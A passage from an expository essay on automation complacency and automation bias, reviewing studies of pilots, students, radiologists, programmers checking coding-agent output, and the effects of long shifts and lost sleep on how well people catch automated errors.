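If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, any evidence that favours a target is enough to report one when prevalence is 50%, but at 1% the evidence has to favour it by 99 to 1. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, any evidence that favours a target is enough at 1% too. An observer who demands more evidence when targets are rare may therefore be behaving sensibly, or she may be giving too little weight to the harm of a miss.

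### Is "complacency" an explanation or an accusation?

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in 2004 that complacency is a *folk model*, an everyday label that seems to explain a problem but only renames it. For example, an investigator might find that a pilot missed a warning, conclude that he was complacent, and cite the missed warning as evidence. Used this way, the concept cannot be disproved, because any miss can count as evidence for it.

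The official definitions give them some support. A coding manual for NASA's collection of aviation incident reports, quoted by Parasuraman and colleagues in 1992, defined complacency as "self-satisfaction which may result in non-vigilance". Nobody can tell from an incident report whether a pilot was self-satisfied, and a worried, overworked pilot can fail to check a gauge just as easily.

Investigators also use the word "complacency" outside automation. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, describes how the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch reviewed accidents and near misses among track workers since 2005. "Complacency and over familiarity" appeared in 75% of them, more often than any other factor. In one near miss, near Doncaster in 2015, a team had walked back along an open line without trouble, assumed after lunch that they could do so again, and agreed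 afterwards that they had been complacent. Saying that one safe trip had lowered their estimate of the risk would be more informative. Gemma Innes-Jones, a human-factors specialist whose work the article discusses, recommends describing such cases as misjudged or tolerated risk rather than complacency.

Complacency researchers can answer the charge that the concept is untestable, because their version of it does not depend on states of mind. They predict that under certain conditions people will look less at an automated display and miss more of its failures, and they can measure the looking separately from the misses. The prediction can fail, as it largely did for Thackray and Touchstone. An accident report that infers complacency from the accident is still open to that charge, because there is seldom a record of where the operator was looking.

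Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that a person with several things to watch cannot watch all of them continuously, so even someone who divides her attention perfectly will miss some failures. Before calling her complacent, a researcher has to show that she looked less often than she should have. Otherwise, they wrote, the behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted by Aerossurance).

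The 1993 experiment does not quite prove complacency by this standard, because it compared the two groups with each other and not with an ideal rate of checking. The group whose automation varied in reliability may have checked too much. The instructions favoured the manual tasks, and participants saw no consequences when they missed a failure, so checking rarely may have been a reasonable way to follow the instructions.

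*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigned penalties to looking and to not looking, calculated the monitoring strategy with the lowest penalty for a simulation of this kind, and compared it with published data. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than this optimal strategy. But their monitoring became more efficient with time, whereas complacency should have made it worse. The result supports Moray and Inagaki's point that a low detection rate is not enough to show complacency, though it also suggests that people were not dividing their attention very well. How far they were from the optimal strategy depends on the penalties that the modellers chose.

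Studies of decision aids give another reason to doubt that people rely on machines optimally. In *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, participants discriminated better with an aid, but they were still highly inefficient compared with an ideal user, whatever form the aid's judgments took. They were combining the aid's judgments with their own, not deciding when to look at a gauge. Still, if people use a reliability figure poorly in this simpler task, they probably don't use it very well in the harder one.

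### When is a check worth its cost?

Moray and Inagaki's objection can be put as a calculation. A check pays when

error rate × chance of catching the error × cost of a miss > cost of the check.

Suppose a check takes one minute and catches 80% of errors, and a missed error takes 10,000 minutes of work to fix, about a month for one person.

| Machine's error rate | Expected saving per check | Worth a minute? |
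|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 minutes | Yes |
| 1 in 8,000 | 1 minute | Break-even |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.08 minutes (about 5 seconds) | No |

An operator who skips the check is making a mistake if the machine's error rate is one in 1,000, but she is right to skip it if the rate is one in 100,000. Even then, she will be responsible for a large loss if the machine makes an error she didn't check for. An investigator who sees only the loss will probably call her complacent at either error rate.

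The calculation assumes that she knows the error rate, but she usually has no good way to find it out. If the rate were one in 8,000, she would find an error about once in 10,000 checks, because she misses a fifth of the errors. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 8,000, she would need about 30,000 checks in a row without finding an error, which would take 500 hours at a minute each. Most people will feel sure of a machine long before then, perhaps after a few hundred checks without finding an error, even though they could easily get that result from a machine with an error rate of one in 1,000.

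The error rate can also change without notice. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* draws on a 2026 experiment in which 60 people used aids that started out 75% or 90% reliable and in some conditions became slightly worse. Such a change is hard for an operator to detect, partly because the number of errors varies by chance. An aid that is right 90% of the time makes an average of ten errors in 100 decisions, and one that is right 85% of the time makes fifteen. But the better aid will make fifteen or more errors in about one of every fourteen sets of 100 decisions, so even someone who records every error could not be certain that anything had changed. If a machine errs only once in thousands of decisions, a single operator has almost no chance of noticing a small change.

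The formula therefore leaves out a second benefit of checking, which is information about whether the machine is still reliable enough to leave unchecked. An operator who stops checking altogether stops getting that information. This is probably the best reply to the claim that neglecting a reliable machine is rational. It justifies occasional checks even where no single check would be worth the effort on its own, but it does not justify checking everything.

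The answer also depends on whose losses go into the formula. Suppose the operator personally bears 1% of the loss from a missed error, or 100 minutes. At an error rate of one in 1,000, a check takes her one minute and saves her 0.08 minutes on average, so skipping it is in her interest. She would benefit from checking only if the error rate were above one in 80. When the losses to everyone affected are counted, the same one-minute check saves eight minutes on average.

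RTInsights' *When the Monitoring AI Is Usually Right, Your Team Stops Watching*, a trade article about AI systems that screen transactions and network traffic, calls reliance on such a system rational once it has been right for months. In the pattern it describes, everyone behaves sensibly, but missed fraud turns up later in another part of the business, where nobody can trace it to a decision. Relying on the system may be rational for the team checking it, but not necessarily for the company or its customers.

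The check that the Royal Majesty's officers neglected, comparing GPS with Loran-C, would have taken little effort for what it was worth. GPS had worked well on the ship for about three and a half years, or roughly 30,000 hours. If the officers had made the comparison in every one of those hours, with an 80% chance of preventing one $7 million grounding, each comparison would have been worth about $180. That figure is too high, because it comes from a ship already known to have run aground. If only one ship in twenty ever had such an accident, a comparison would still be worth about $9, for perhaps a minute of an officer's time. Because the error grew slowly, even one comparison per watch would have given the officers several chances to find it, with a quarter of the work.

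## Why do people accept a wrong answer when the evidence against it is available?

Many automated systems give the operator an answer, such as which engine has failed or how suspicious a mammogram looks. When the answer is wrong, the operator can often discover this from instruments or data within reach, yet people frequently accept it, which is called a commission error. Some never look at the evidence, while others look at it and still accept the answer.

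### Three proposed causes

In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey suggested three reasons why people rely on a machine's answer instead of their own judgment.

The simplest explanation is that accepting the answer saves effort. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, who did much of the early research on pilots, describe people as using automated cues as a rule of thumb. People sometimes do this on purpose. For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One had checked the system's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Another admitted to checking poorly and blamed a lack of discipline, not a lack of awareness.

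People may also accept a wrong answer because they see the machine as an authority. A junior doctor who disagrees with software trained on a million scans may reasonably wonder whether the mistake is their own.

The remaining explanation is that people share responsibility with a machine as they would with a colleague. People often work less hard in a group than alone, which psychologists call *social loafing*. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, cites a 1989 experiment in which people watched a screen for brief flashes and made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as alone.

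These explanations lead to different predictions. If people are saving effort, they should judge well when the evidence takes no effort to find. If they are deferring to authority, they should prefer the machine's answer even when they can see the evidence against it. If they are sharing responsibility, they should check more when they alone are responsible for the result.

### Pilots in simulators

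In *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992), flight crews in a simulator had to decide which of two engines was more badly damaged and shut it down. Of the crews with an electronic checklist, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those with a paper one. The decision was evidently hard even with a paper checklist, so the electronic one can account for only part of the 75%. Simulator studies also tend to have few crews, so the direction of the difference matters more than the exact percentages.

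In 1998, Mosier and colleagues reported an experiment with pilots of *glass-cockpit* aircraft, which show flight information on computer screens. The system displayed a false engine-fire warning while the other engine indications stayed normal. Every pilot acted on the warning. Afterwards, 67% of them remembered other evidence of a fire, although there had been none.

The pilots may have formed these false memories while flying, by "seeing" the signs they expected, or later, when someone asked them to explain their decision. Either way, an investigator could not rely on their accounts to find out what they had checked.

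Acting on the warning may have been sensible, since ignoring a real fire would do far more harm than shutting down a healthy engine. But checking the other indications takes a few seconds, and the difference in harm does not justify skipping that check. It does not excuse the 1992 crews either, because shutting down the wrong one of two engines leaves an aircraft flying on the damaged one.

The 1998 study also tested the idea of shared responsibility. The researchers made some pilots more accountable for their performance than others, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this pattern only in a later analysis. Feeling accountable may not have caused the checking, because careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

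### Students with perfectly accurate gauges

People also miss things without automation, so Skitka compared students who had an automated aid with students who did not. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published what appears to be the same experiment in 1999. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed certain points on a map. They had to respond to 100 events in a little over an hour.

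For half of the students, the aid announced events and recommended what to press. It missed six events and gave wrong instructions for six others. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always right, so they had good reason to ignore the aid whenever it contradicted the gauges or map.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
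| Misses at the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.9 | – |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed about 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided students' accuracy as 65%, but an average of 2.44 misses in six events makes it 59%.) Only one student followed none of the six wrong instructions, and nine of the 39 in the analysis followed all of them.

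Even so, the students did better overall with the aid than without it. With it, they gave about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events and about six fewer on the events it got wrong. That is a net benefit if every event matters equally, but not if the aid tends to fail at the events that matter most.

The students do not seem to have trusted the aid blindly, since they estimated on average that it had announced 81% of events when it had announced 94%. The aid also seems to have saved them little effort. Students with the aid found the session just as difficult, said they had tried just as hard, and followed the target no more accurately than students without it. As in Parasuraman's fuel-tank experiments, it is unclear what they did with the attention they withdrew from the gauges.

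Errors were most strongly associated with feeling less responsible. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66) and missed more of the unannounced events (0.44). Students who estimated that the aid often gave bad instructions made fewer errors. Skitka's text has this last result reversed, but the correlations between estimated failures and errors are negative. The students answered these questions after the session, so those who had followed the aid throughout may have described it as responsible for that reason, and those who had caught its mistakes would have known that it made them.

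Skitka then tested whether a second person would help. Forty-eight students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, with one student flying and the other helping to monitor while solving multiplication problems. Pairs missed about as many unannounced events and followed about as many wrong instructions as people working alone. Across the whole experiment, people missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. The second student may have helped a little while social loafing cancelled the benefit, or the multiplication may have left that student no time to monitor. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions made no difference, but teaching students about both kinds of error in advance reduced how often they followed wrong instructions.

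### Failing to look or refusing to believe

A student who followed a wrong instruction might never have looked at the gauge, or she might have seen the conflict and believed the aid. To separate these possibilities, Skitka wrote scenarios that showed the reader both pieces of information.

In one scenario, an aircraft's computer reports a fire in engine 1 and recommends shutting it down, but the gauges indicate that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. Seventy students decided which engine to shut down in 18 versions of this scenario, which varied in how reliable the computer and the gauges were and how far away the nearest airport was. Skitka scored each choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, so students had no overall preference for the computer. They mostly followed whichever source was more reliable.

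Scenarios about a car and a nuclear power plant gave similar results. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they fail to look for other evidence, not because they see it and dismiss it. This fits the effort explanation better than the authority explanation. In the aircraft scenario, however, one cluster of students leaned towards the computer and another towards the gauges, and their preferences cancelled out in the average.

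In the car and nuclear scenarios, students also preferred doing something to doing nothing. When the power plant's computer recommended an emergency shutdown and the gauges looked normal, students tended to side with the computer (an average of 0.36). When the gauges indicated a problem and the computer did not, they sided with the gauges (−0.38). In most of the earlier simulator studies, the aid had recommended an action while the instruments implied that none was necessary. Some of the errors in those studies may therefore reflect a bias towards action and have little to do with automation.

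### Looking without seeing

Participants in Skitka's scenarios were told what the gauges meant, but a real operator has to open the right display and work out that the numbers contradict the machine. Manzey and colleagues studied this task with AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Automatic controllers keep the cabin's oxygen, pressure, temperature and other conditions within limits. When a part breaks, a computer aid identifies the fault and recommends a repair. The operator can accept the diagnosis at once or first open readings such as tank levels and flow rates to check it.

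Suppose the aid diagnoses a leak in the oxygen tank. If the diagnosis is right, the tank should be emptying faster than oxygen flows into the cabin. If the two rates match, there is no leak, and an operator who compares them can reject the diagnosis.

The researchers knew which readings participants needed to test each diagnosis, and the software recorded which ones they opened. After a run of correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Some participants accepted it without opening all the relevant readings, as Skitka's conclusion would predict. But about half of everyone who accepted it had opened every reading that refuted it.

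This is usually called *looked but did not see*. The name goes slightly beyond the evidence, because a record of clicks shows that a number was on the screen, but not that the operator took it in. She may have opened the reading out of routine and hardly read it. She may have read it and judged that it fitted the diagnosis because she expected the diagnosis to be right. Or she may have noticed the conflict and assumed that the aid was right. Only the last case involves deferring to the aid's authority. Parasuraman and Manzey favoured an explanation based on attention, in which people look at the data without fully processing it.

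An operator who never opened the readings might check more if they were quicker to reach or if she had less other work. Neither change would help a second operator who had already opened them all. The second operator needs to interpret the readings better, for example by working out what the flow rate would be if the diagnosis were wrong, and only then looking at it. A rule that operators must open every reading would make the first operator check, but the second already does so, and her log would show full compliance even if she accepted a wrong diagnosis.

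Alberdi (2009) makes a similar argument about computer support in general. The term "over-reliance" suggests a single fault in the user, but several mechanisms can produce the same error. Organisations then tend to respond with training or new procedures, which address only some of those mechanisms.

### Radiologists

Radiologists use a standard scale, BI-RADS, to grade how suspicious a mammogram looks. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested grade that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and 45.5% among very experienced ones.

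Experience helped a good deal, but even the very experienced readers graded more than half of these mammograms incorrectly. They had the evidence in front of them in the mammograms they were grading, unlike a pilot who has not opened the display that shows it.

The experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The radiologists scored 80% on mammograms with a correct suggestion, which may have helped them, so they might have scored lower with no suggestion. A wrong grade also matters less than a missed cancer, because the two lowest grades for a completed reading both lead to routine screening. And the AI was not real, which is why Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* calls it "purported". The researchers chose the suggestions and made 12 of the last 40 wrong, probably far more than a hospital would tolerate. But an AI that errs this often gives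 its users many chances to become suspicious, so radiologists might accept an even larger share of the errors of a system that rarely makes any.

In an eye-tracking study described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median reader's sensitivity (the share of cancers found, not d′) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. The readers also fixated less on these cases and looked at them for less time, so they probably had not searched properly for at least some of the cancers they missed. If the AI's errors were its own rather than arranged by the researchers, the cancers it missed may also have been harder to see than the others.

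In a Radiological Society of North America press release, Dratsch suggested that making users feel accountable for their decisions could reduce automation bias. The 1998 experiment with pilots only weakly supports this.

### When AI helps, and when doctors ignore it

Laboratory studies that plant many errors show how people respond to bad advice, but not whether the advice does more harm than good overall. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. The reading workload was 44% lower with AI support.

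If the radiologists had accepted many false all-clears, more cancers should have been diagnosed between screening rounds. The rate of these cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, so there was no sign of an increase, though the difference was not significant. The trial did not measure how the radiologists responded to the AI's mistakes. They may have accepted many of them without raising the rate, if the AI helped them find more cancers than it caused them to miss.

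In another trial in the review, physicians worked through written cases, some with access to the language model GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%, so physicians with access must often have failed to obtain its better answers or declined to use them. This is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to defer to machines.

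The desire to save effort may explain both results. Accepting a suggested grade beside a mammogram takes no work, whereas a physician who consults a language model has to write a question, read a long reply and fit it into her own reasoning. Nobody has tested this comparison directly, though, and the tasks differed in many other ways. Physicians also do not always resist language models. In a different trial that Sánchez reviews, wrong advice from a model misled even physicians who had received AI training.

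Sánchez considers the evidence of benefit in image-based tasks stronger than the evidence of automation bias, which comes from single studies or studies with weaker designs. That is a fair judgment about medicine. The older experiments with pilots and students make automation bias in medicine more credible, but they provide little evidence of how much it harms patients.

### Programmers and coding agents

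A *coding agent* is an AI system that writes and edits code with little help from its user, who then has to judge the result. After the interviews described above, Dissanayake and colleagues ran an experiment in which 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with such an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a *silent defect*, meaning that it broke a stated requirement but passed the automatic checks. In the last two the defect was visible, because the checks failed and a comment explained the problem. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

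Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). They found the visible defects readily, as expected, because the comment identified the problem and participants had to pass the checks before moving on. The difference is therefore mainly a sign of how much people depended on the checks.

One silent defect was in code that added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would not reveal it. A participant could find it by reading the code, or by entering a $50 charge and a $50 refund and seeing a balance of $50 instead of zero. Either way, she had to consider that the code might handle refunds incorrectly.

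Most participants did check. In 65 of the 71 tasks they did something beyond running the compulsory checks, but what they did often had no chance of exposing the defect. The 43 failures break down as follows:

| How far the participant got | Defects left unfixed |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own code | 23 |
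| Tested a specific requirement, but not the faulty one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

The five people who had the evidence and did not recognise it resemble the AutoCAMS operators who looked but did not see. They account for only 12% of the failures here, compared with about half in AutoCAMS, probably because the tasks differ. AutoCAMS operators choose from a fixed set of readings and can fairly easily open all the right ones, whereas programmers have to invent a test that would expose the error. Most of the programmers who failed never devised one.

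Participants were also usually confident when they were wrong. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect than when they had not (4.30 against 4.12 in the first three tasks, and 4.22 against 3.94 in the last three). A company that asks programmers to request a second review whenever they feel unsure would therefore miss most of these defects.

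Ratings of thoroughness were somewhat more informative. The sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking almost a point higher, on average, on the task where they succeeded. Time was a clearer sign, averaging 10.8 minutes on silent defects that participants fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference does not measure how much longer they spent looking. Those who succeeded also spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish success from failure.

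As with the radiologists, more skilled programmers did better. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A programmer who delegates work to agents every day gets plenty of practice accepting their code, but not necessarily finding faults in it.

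The experiment had no group that reviewed code written by a person or wrote the code themselves, so it measures how well people oversee an agent but can't show how much worse they do because of it. Some defects may just have been hard to find, since the share that participants fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on the refunds task. The stakes were also low, and one participant admitted putting in less effort for that reason.

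After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their code had performed, and the share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to check than before, but they recognised the defect more often when they checked. Seeing their mistakes may have helped, though practice with the tasks could explain some of the improvement.

A visible failure by the agent had no overall effect on whether participants fixed silent defects in later tasks, but it may have had a brief one. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible one, and 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the size of the gap is very uncertain, but a single success may be enough to make people stop looking for errors again.

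## What do long shifts and lost sleep add?

The programmers in that experiment did six short tasks, and the experiment did not deprive them of sleep the night before. Many operators work eight- or twelve-hour shifts, often at night. By the end of such a shift, an operator has been awake for a long time, her body clock is at a later point in its daily cycle, and she has made many decisions. She may also have worked for hours without a break, which adds the vigilance decrement.

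These four things do not always go together. Suppose two radiologists each finish a twelve-hour shift. One got up at 06:00 and finishes at 19:00, after 13 hours awake. The other got up at 10:00 the previous morning and finishes at 07:00, after 21 hours awake and at a much worse time of day for staying alert.

### Hours awake and the body clock

Sleep researchers often measure fatigue with the *psychomotor vigilance task*. A person watches a screen, usually for ten minutes, and presses a button as soon as a counter starts running. The counter starts at unpredictable intervals of a few seconds. Rested young adults take about 0.3 seconds to respond. A response that takes longer than half a second counts as a *lapse*.

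Tired people still give many quick responses, but they lapse more often, especially towards the end of a test. Maire, Reichert and colleagues (2014), in *Time-on-task decrement in vigilance is modulated by inter-individual vulnerability*, tested 29 people during 40 hours without sleep and again while they napped for 80 minutes in every four hours. In both conditions, lapses increased from the first three minutes of the test to the last three, but on a standardised scale the increase was about four times as large without sleep. That ratio is rough, because the researchers analysed the two conditions separately. Still, a tired operator probably needs a break sooner than a rested one.

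Losing a little sleep every night can also slow people's responses. In *Effects of Partial and Acute Total Sleep Deprivation on Performance* (Lo, Groeger and colleagues, 2012), 36 people spent six hours a night in bed in one part of the experiment and ten hours in the other. After six nights, their slowest responses were at 80% of their starting speed with six hours in bed and 93% with ten. Staying up all night after either schedule roughly halved that speed from one day to the next.

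Performance fell much less on a harder test, in which participants had to say whether each item in a series matched the one three places earlier. Their accuracy barely changed after six short nights, and after the night without sleep it was about 91% of the previous day's level. Speed and accuracy are not directly comparable, but standardised effect sizes also showed a smaller decline on this test. A tired operator may therefore be slow to notice a fault but reason fairly well about it once she knows about it. On easier versions of the test, short sleep also made people more willing to answer that there was no match, similar to the stricter criterion that observers adopt during a watch.

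Hours awake and time of day are hard to separate in ordinary life, because most people who are up at 4 a.m. have been up since the previous morning. Zitting, Münch and colleagues (2018) separated them in *Young adults are more vulnerable to chronic sleep deficiency* by putting 24 people on a 28-hour day for three weeks. The body clock cannot adjust to a day that long, so it kept to roughly 24 hours while bedtime moved four hours later each day. Participants therefore reached each phase of the body clock after different lengths of time awake. They also had only 6.5 hours in bed per 28-hour day, so they built up a shortage of sleep. Lapses of attention increased with hours awake and from week to week. They peaked two to six hours after body temperature reached its minimum, which for most people means early morning.

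Long hours awake and early morning together impair people more than the sum of their separate effects. According to *Human data at odds and in confirmation of the two-process model*, 25 hours awake made only a small difference on a test at 22:00, and people awake for 5 to 10 hours did fairly well at 06:00. But people awake for 20 to 25 hours were severely impaired at 06:00. The radiologist who finishes at 07:00 is close to that combination. If she had slept until 18:00 before the shift, she would probably be much less impaired at the same hour.

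People seem to judge their own state badly when sleep loss builds up slowly. In one experiment, healthy adults spent four, six or eight hours a night in bed for two weeks. Those on four or six hours performed worse and worse, but after an initial rise in sleepiness they felt only slightly sleepier. Lapses rose roughly in line with the total hours awake beyond about 15.8 a day. By that measure, someone who sleeps six hours a night builds up about 30 excess hours in two weeks, compared with 24 for someone who has just stayed awake for 40 hours. In Zitting's experiment, too, participants felt sleepiest in the second week but lapsed most in the third, and the younger ones lapsed more than the older ones without feeling any sleepier.

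### The number of decisions already made

*Decision fatigue* is the idea that making decisions tires people and makes their later decisions worse. Researchers usually measure it by how many cases a person has handled, or how many hours they have worked, since starting or last taking a break. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* describes two of the best-known findings, that Israeli parole boards were more favourable to prisoners early in the day and after lunch, and that primary care doctors prescribed more antibiotics as their shifts went on. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* describes a study of about 600,000 forecasts by financial analysts, who became less accurate as they issued more forecasts in a day.

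The order of cases may explain some of these patterns. If patients with infections tend to come late in the afternoon, doctors will prescribe more antibiotics then, even if they aren't tired. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) also complain that researchers can attribute almost any change late in a shift to fatigue after the fact.

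The researchers therefore fixed their predictions in advance and tested them on nurses who answer a Swedish telephone health line and rate how urgently each caller needs care. Calls reach the nurses more or less at random, so when shifts overlapped, nurses who had worked since the morning took the same mix of calls as colleagues who had recently arrived. The researchers compared the two groups' ratings, and also compared ratings before and after breaks. They expected tired nurses to fall back on their own most common rating and to rate calls as more urgent, but found no sign of either. In every main test, the data were at least 22 times more probable if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted effect.

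This is better evidence than the earlier studies provide, and it counts heavily against decision fatigue as a general effect. But the researchers measured which ratings the nurses chose, not whether those ratings were right. Tired nurses could have given more ratings that were too high and more that were too low without changing the averages.

### A decision aid at four in the morning

The most direct experiment found that sleepy operators relied on the machine less, not more. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) lists the end of a shift among the conditions in which people are least likely to catch a system's errors, but it cites an earlier work for this and offers no data of its own.

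In 2011 Dietrich Manzey, Juliane Reichenbach and Linda Onnasch tested 32 engineering students in Berlin on AutoCAMS, the simulated spacecraft life-support system. Each student worked one session from 10:00 to 14:00 and another from 04:00 to 08:00, after more than 20 hours awake. Half had an aid that only diagnosed faults, while the other half had one that also carried out the repair once the student approved it.

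In each session the students managed faults by hand for 40 minutes, used the aid for two hours, then worked by hand again for another 40 minutes. The researchers had told them the aid was not perfect and that they should check it. It was right every time until the end of its last block in the second session, when it gave a wrong diagnosis. Half the students encountered this error during the day and half at night.

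| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Students who accepted the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Readings opened, out of those needed to test a diagnosis | 92% | 97% |
| Time before ordering a repair | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |

The extra three seconds could just mean that tired students were slower, but slowness does not explain why they opened more readings. But the difference in errors depends on very few people. If one more night student had accepted the diagnosis, the difference would not have been statistically significant at the usual level.

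The tired students were careful, but they rated their effort as higher, and as the night went on they took longer over a side task, clicking an icon to confirm a communication link. Students using the more automated aid diagnosed faults as quickly at night as by day, but they struggled more at night once they had to work by hand again. If automation fails completely, a tired operator who has relied on it for everything may struggle more than one who has been doing part of the work.

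The researchers suggested that the students checked more because they knew they were tired and wanted to avoid mistakes, or because checking helped them stay awake. These explanations may not apply to someone who has slept six hours a night for weeks. She may not feel tired enough to take extra care, and a heavy workload may leave her no time for it.

In *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, Clegg, Wickens and colleagues tested the effect of the body clock separately from lost sleep by having people work at 05:00 or 17:00 without keeping them up beforehand. On AutoCAMS, the 05:00 group again checked the system more, including just before the aid's first wrong diagnosis, but this did not help them find the right answer. Only 17% of repairs for that fault were correct, with no significant difference between the groups. Many participants may not have known what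 the readings implied, since they had about an hour of training on the simulation, compared with a four-hour session and a test for the Berlin students.

Clegg's participants also did a second simulation, with a joystick task and several things to monitor. They detected a red warning light 85% of the time at 17:00 and 64% at 05:00. The drop appeared only when the joystick task was difficult, and detection of the other signals did not fall in the same way, so the drop may be partly due to chance. But it fits Lo's finding that lost sleep harms simple watching more than reasoning, and Clegg and colleagues cite a meta-analysis with the same pattern.

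AutoCAMS sounds an alarm for every fault, so the operator only has to decide whether the diagnosis is right. Many real systems fail without any alarm, and the GPS receiver on the Royal Majesty failed with almost none. An operator who would check a diagnosis carefully at 4 a.m. could still miss a failure that sets off no alarm.

### Radiologists late in a shift

Radiologists are a good group for studying late-shift errors because other doctors often reread their images. The review *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* reports that radiologists' errors came on average 8.97 hours into the shift and peaked between 10 and 12 hours. These figures probably come from *Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy* (Hanna, Lamoureux and colleagues, 2018), which linked discrepancies in 2.9 million examinations to the radiologists' schedules.

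If a radiologist read images at a steady pace for twelve hours and fatigue had no effect, her errors would come six hours into the shift on average. An average close to nine hours suggests that she becomes less accurate as the shift goes on, unless she reads more images in the later hours.

The review also compares how often a second reader seriously disagreed with the first. For MRI and CT scans of blood vessels, the rate was 0.15% by day, 0.20% in the evening and 0.23% overnight. For X-rays, ultrasound and other CT scans, it was 0.13% by day and 0.14% overnight. Per 10,000 examinations, that is eight more disagreements overnight than by day in the first group and one more in the second. The increase is small for any one patient, but it adds up across a large hospital system.

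Smaller studies have mostly found no clear difference between shifts. In *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, reviewers corrected 25.1% of the reports that 14 junior radiologists wrote by day and 21.9% of those they wrote at night, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs*, Huhtanen and colleagues (2023) found no significant difference between morning, evening and night shifts in 1,006 X-rays.

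A *Correction* to that paper adds that trainees made more errors at night, and that 18% of missed diagnoses fell between 15:00 and 17:00, which the researchers attribute to fatigue. That is only about 12 of the 67 missed findings, and the rate of misses in those two hours may not have been high, since they may have been busy.

Time of day is a poor measure of how long someone has worked. *Reporting Discrepancy Resolved by Findings and Time* found that doctors' readings of ankle X-rays tended to be less reliable outside routine hours, but its data did not include how long each doctor had been on duty. Workload also complicates the comparison. In a study described by Radiology Business, trainees had nearly three times the odds of missing something on high-volume shifts, so a tired radiologist on a quiet night might do better than a rested one on a busy afternoon.

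### Can AI make up for a tired user?

A computer does not get sleepy, so it could find what a tired reader misses. The Berlin experiment gives this some support, because students with the more automated aid worked as fast at night as by day.

Evidence also comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 2023 Lu and colleagues reanalysed two randomised trials from a hospital in Wuhan. Without AI, doctors found adenomas in 13.7% of patients examined early in a morning or afternoon session, but in only 5.7% of those examined late. With AI, the figures were 23.0% and 22.1%. The trials assigned patients to AI at random, so the benefit late in a session is fairly secure. The size of the decline without AI is less certain, because appointment times were not random and the 5.7% was only about 15 patients.

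This is a good reason to use AI late in a session, but it does not show that tired doctors catch the AI's errors. An invented example shows how the total can hide a change in checking. Suppose a doctor working alone finds 90% of abnormalities early in a shift and 80% late. An AI system finds 90% at any hour. She accepts all its correct findings and also catches some of the abnormalities it misses:

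| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the doctor alone | 90% | 80% |
| Share of the AI's misses that she catches | 50% | 25% |
| Found by the doctor and AI together | 95% | 92.5% |

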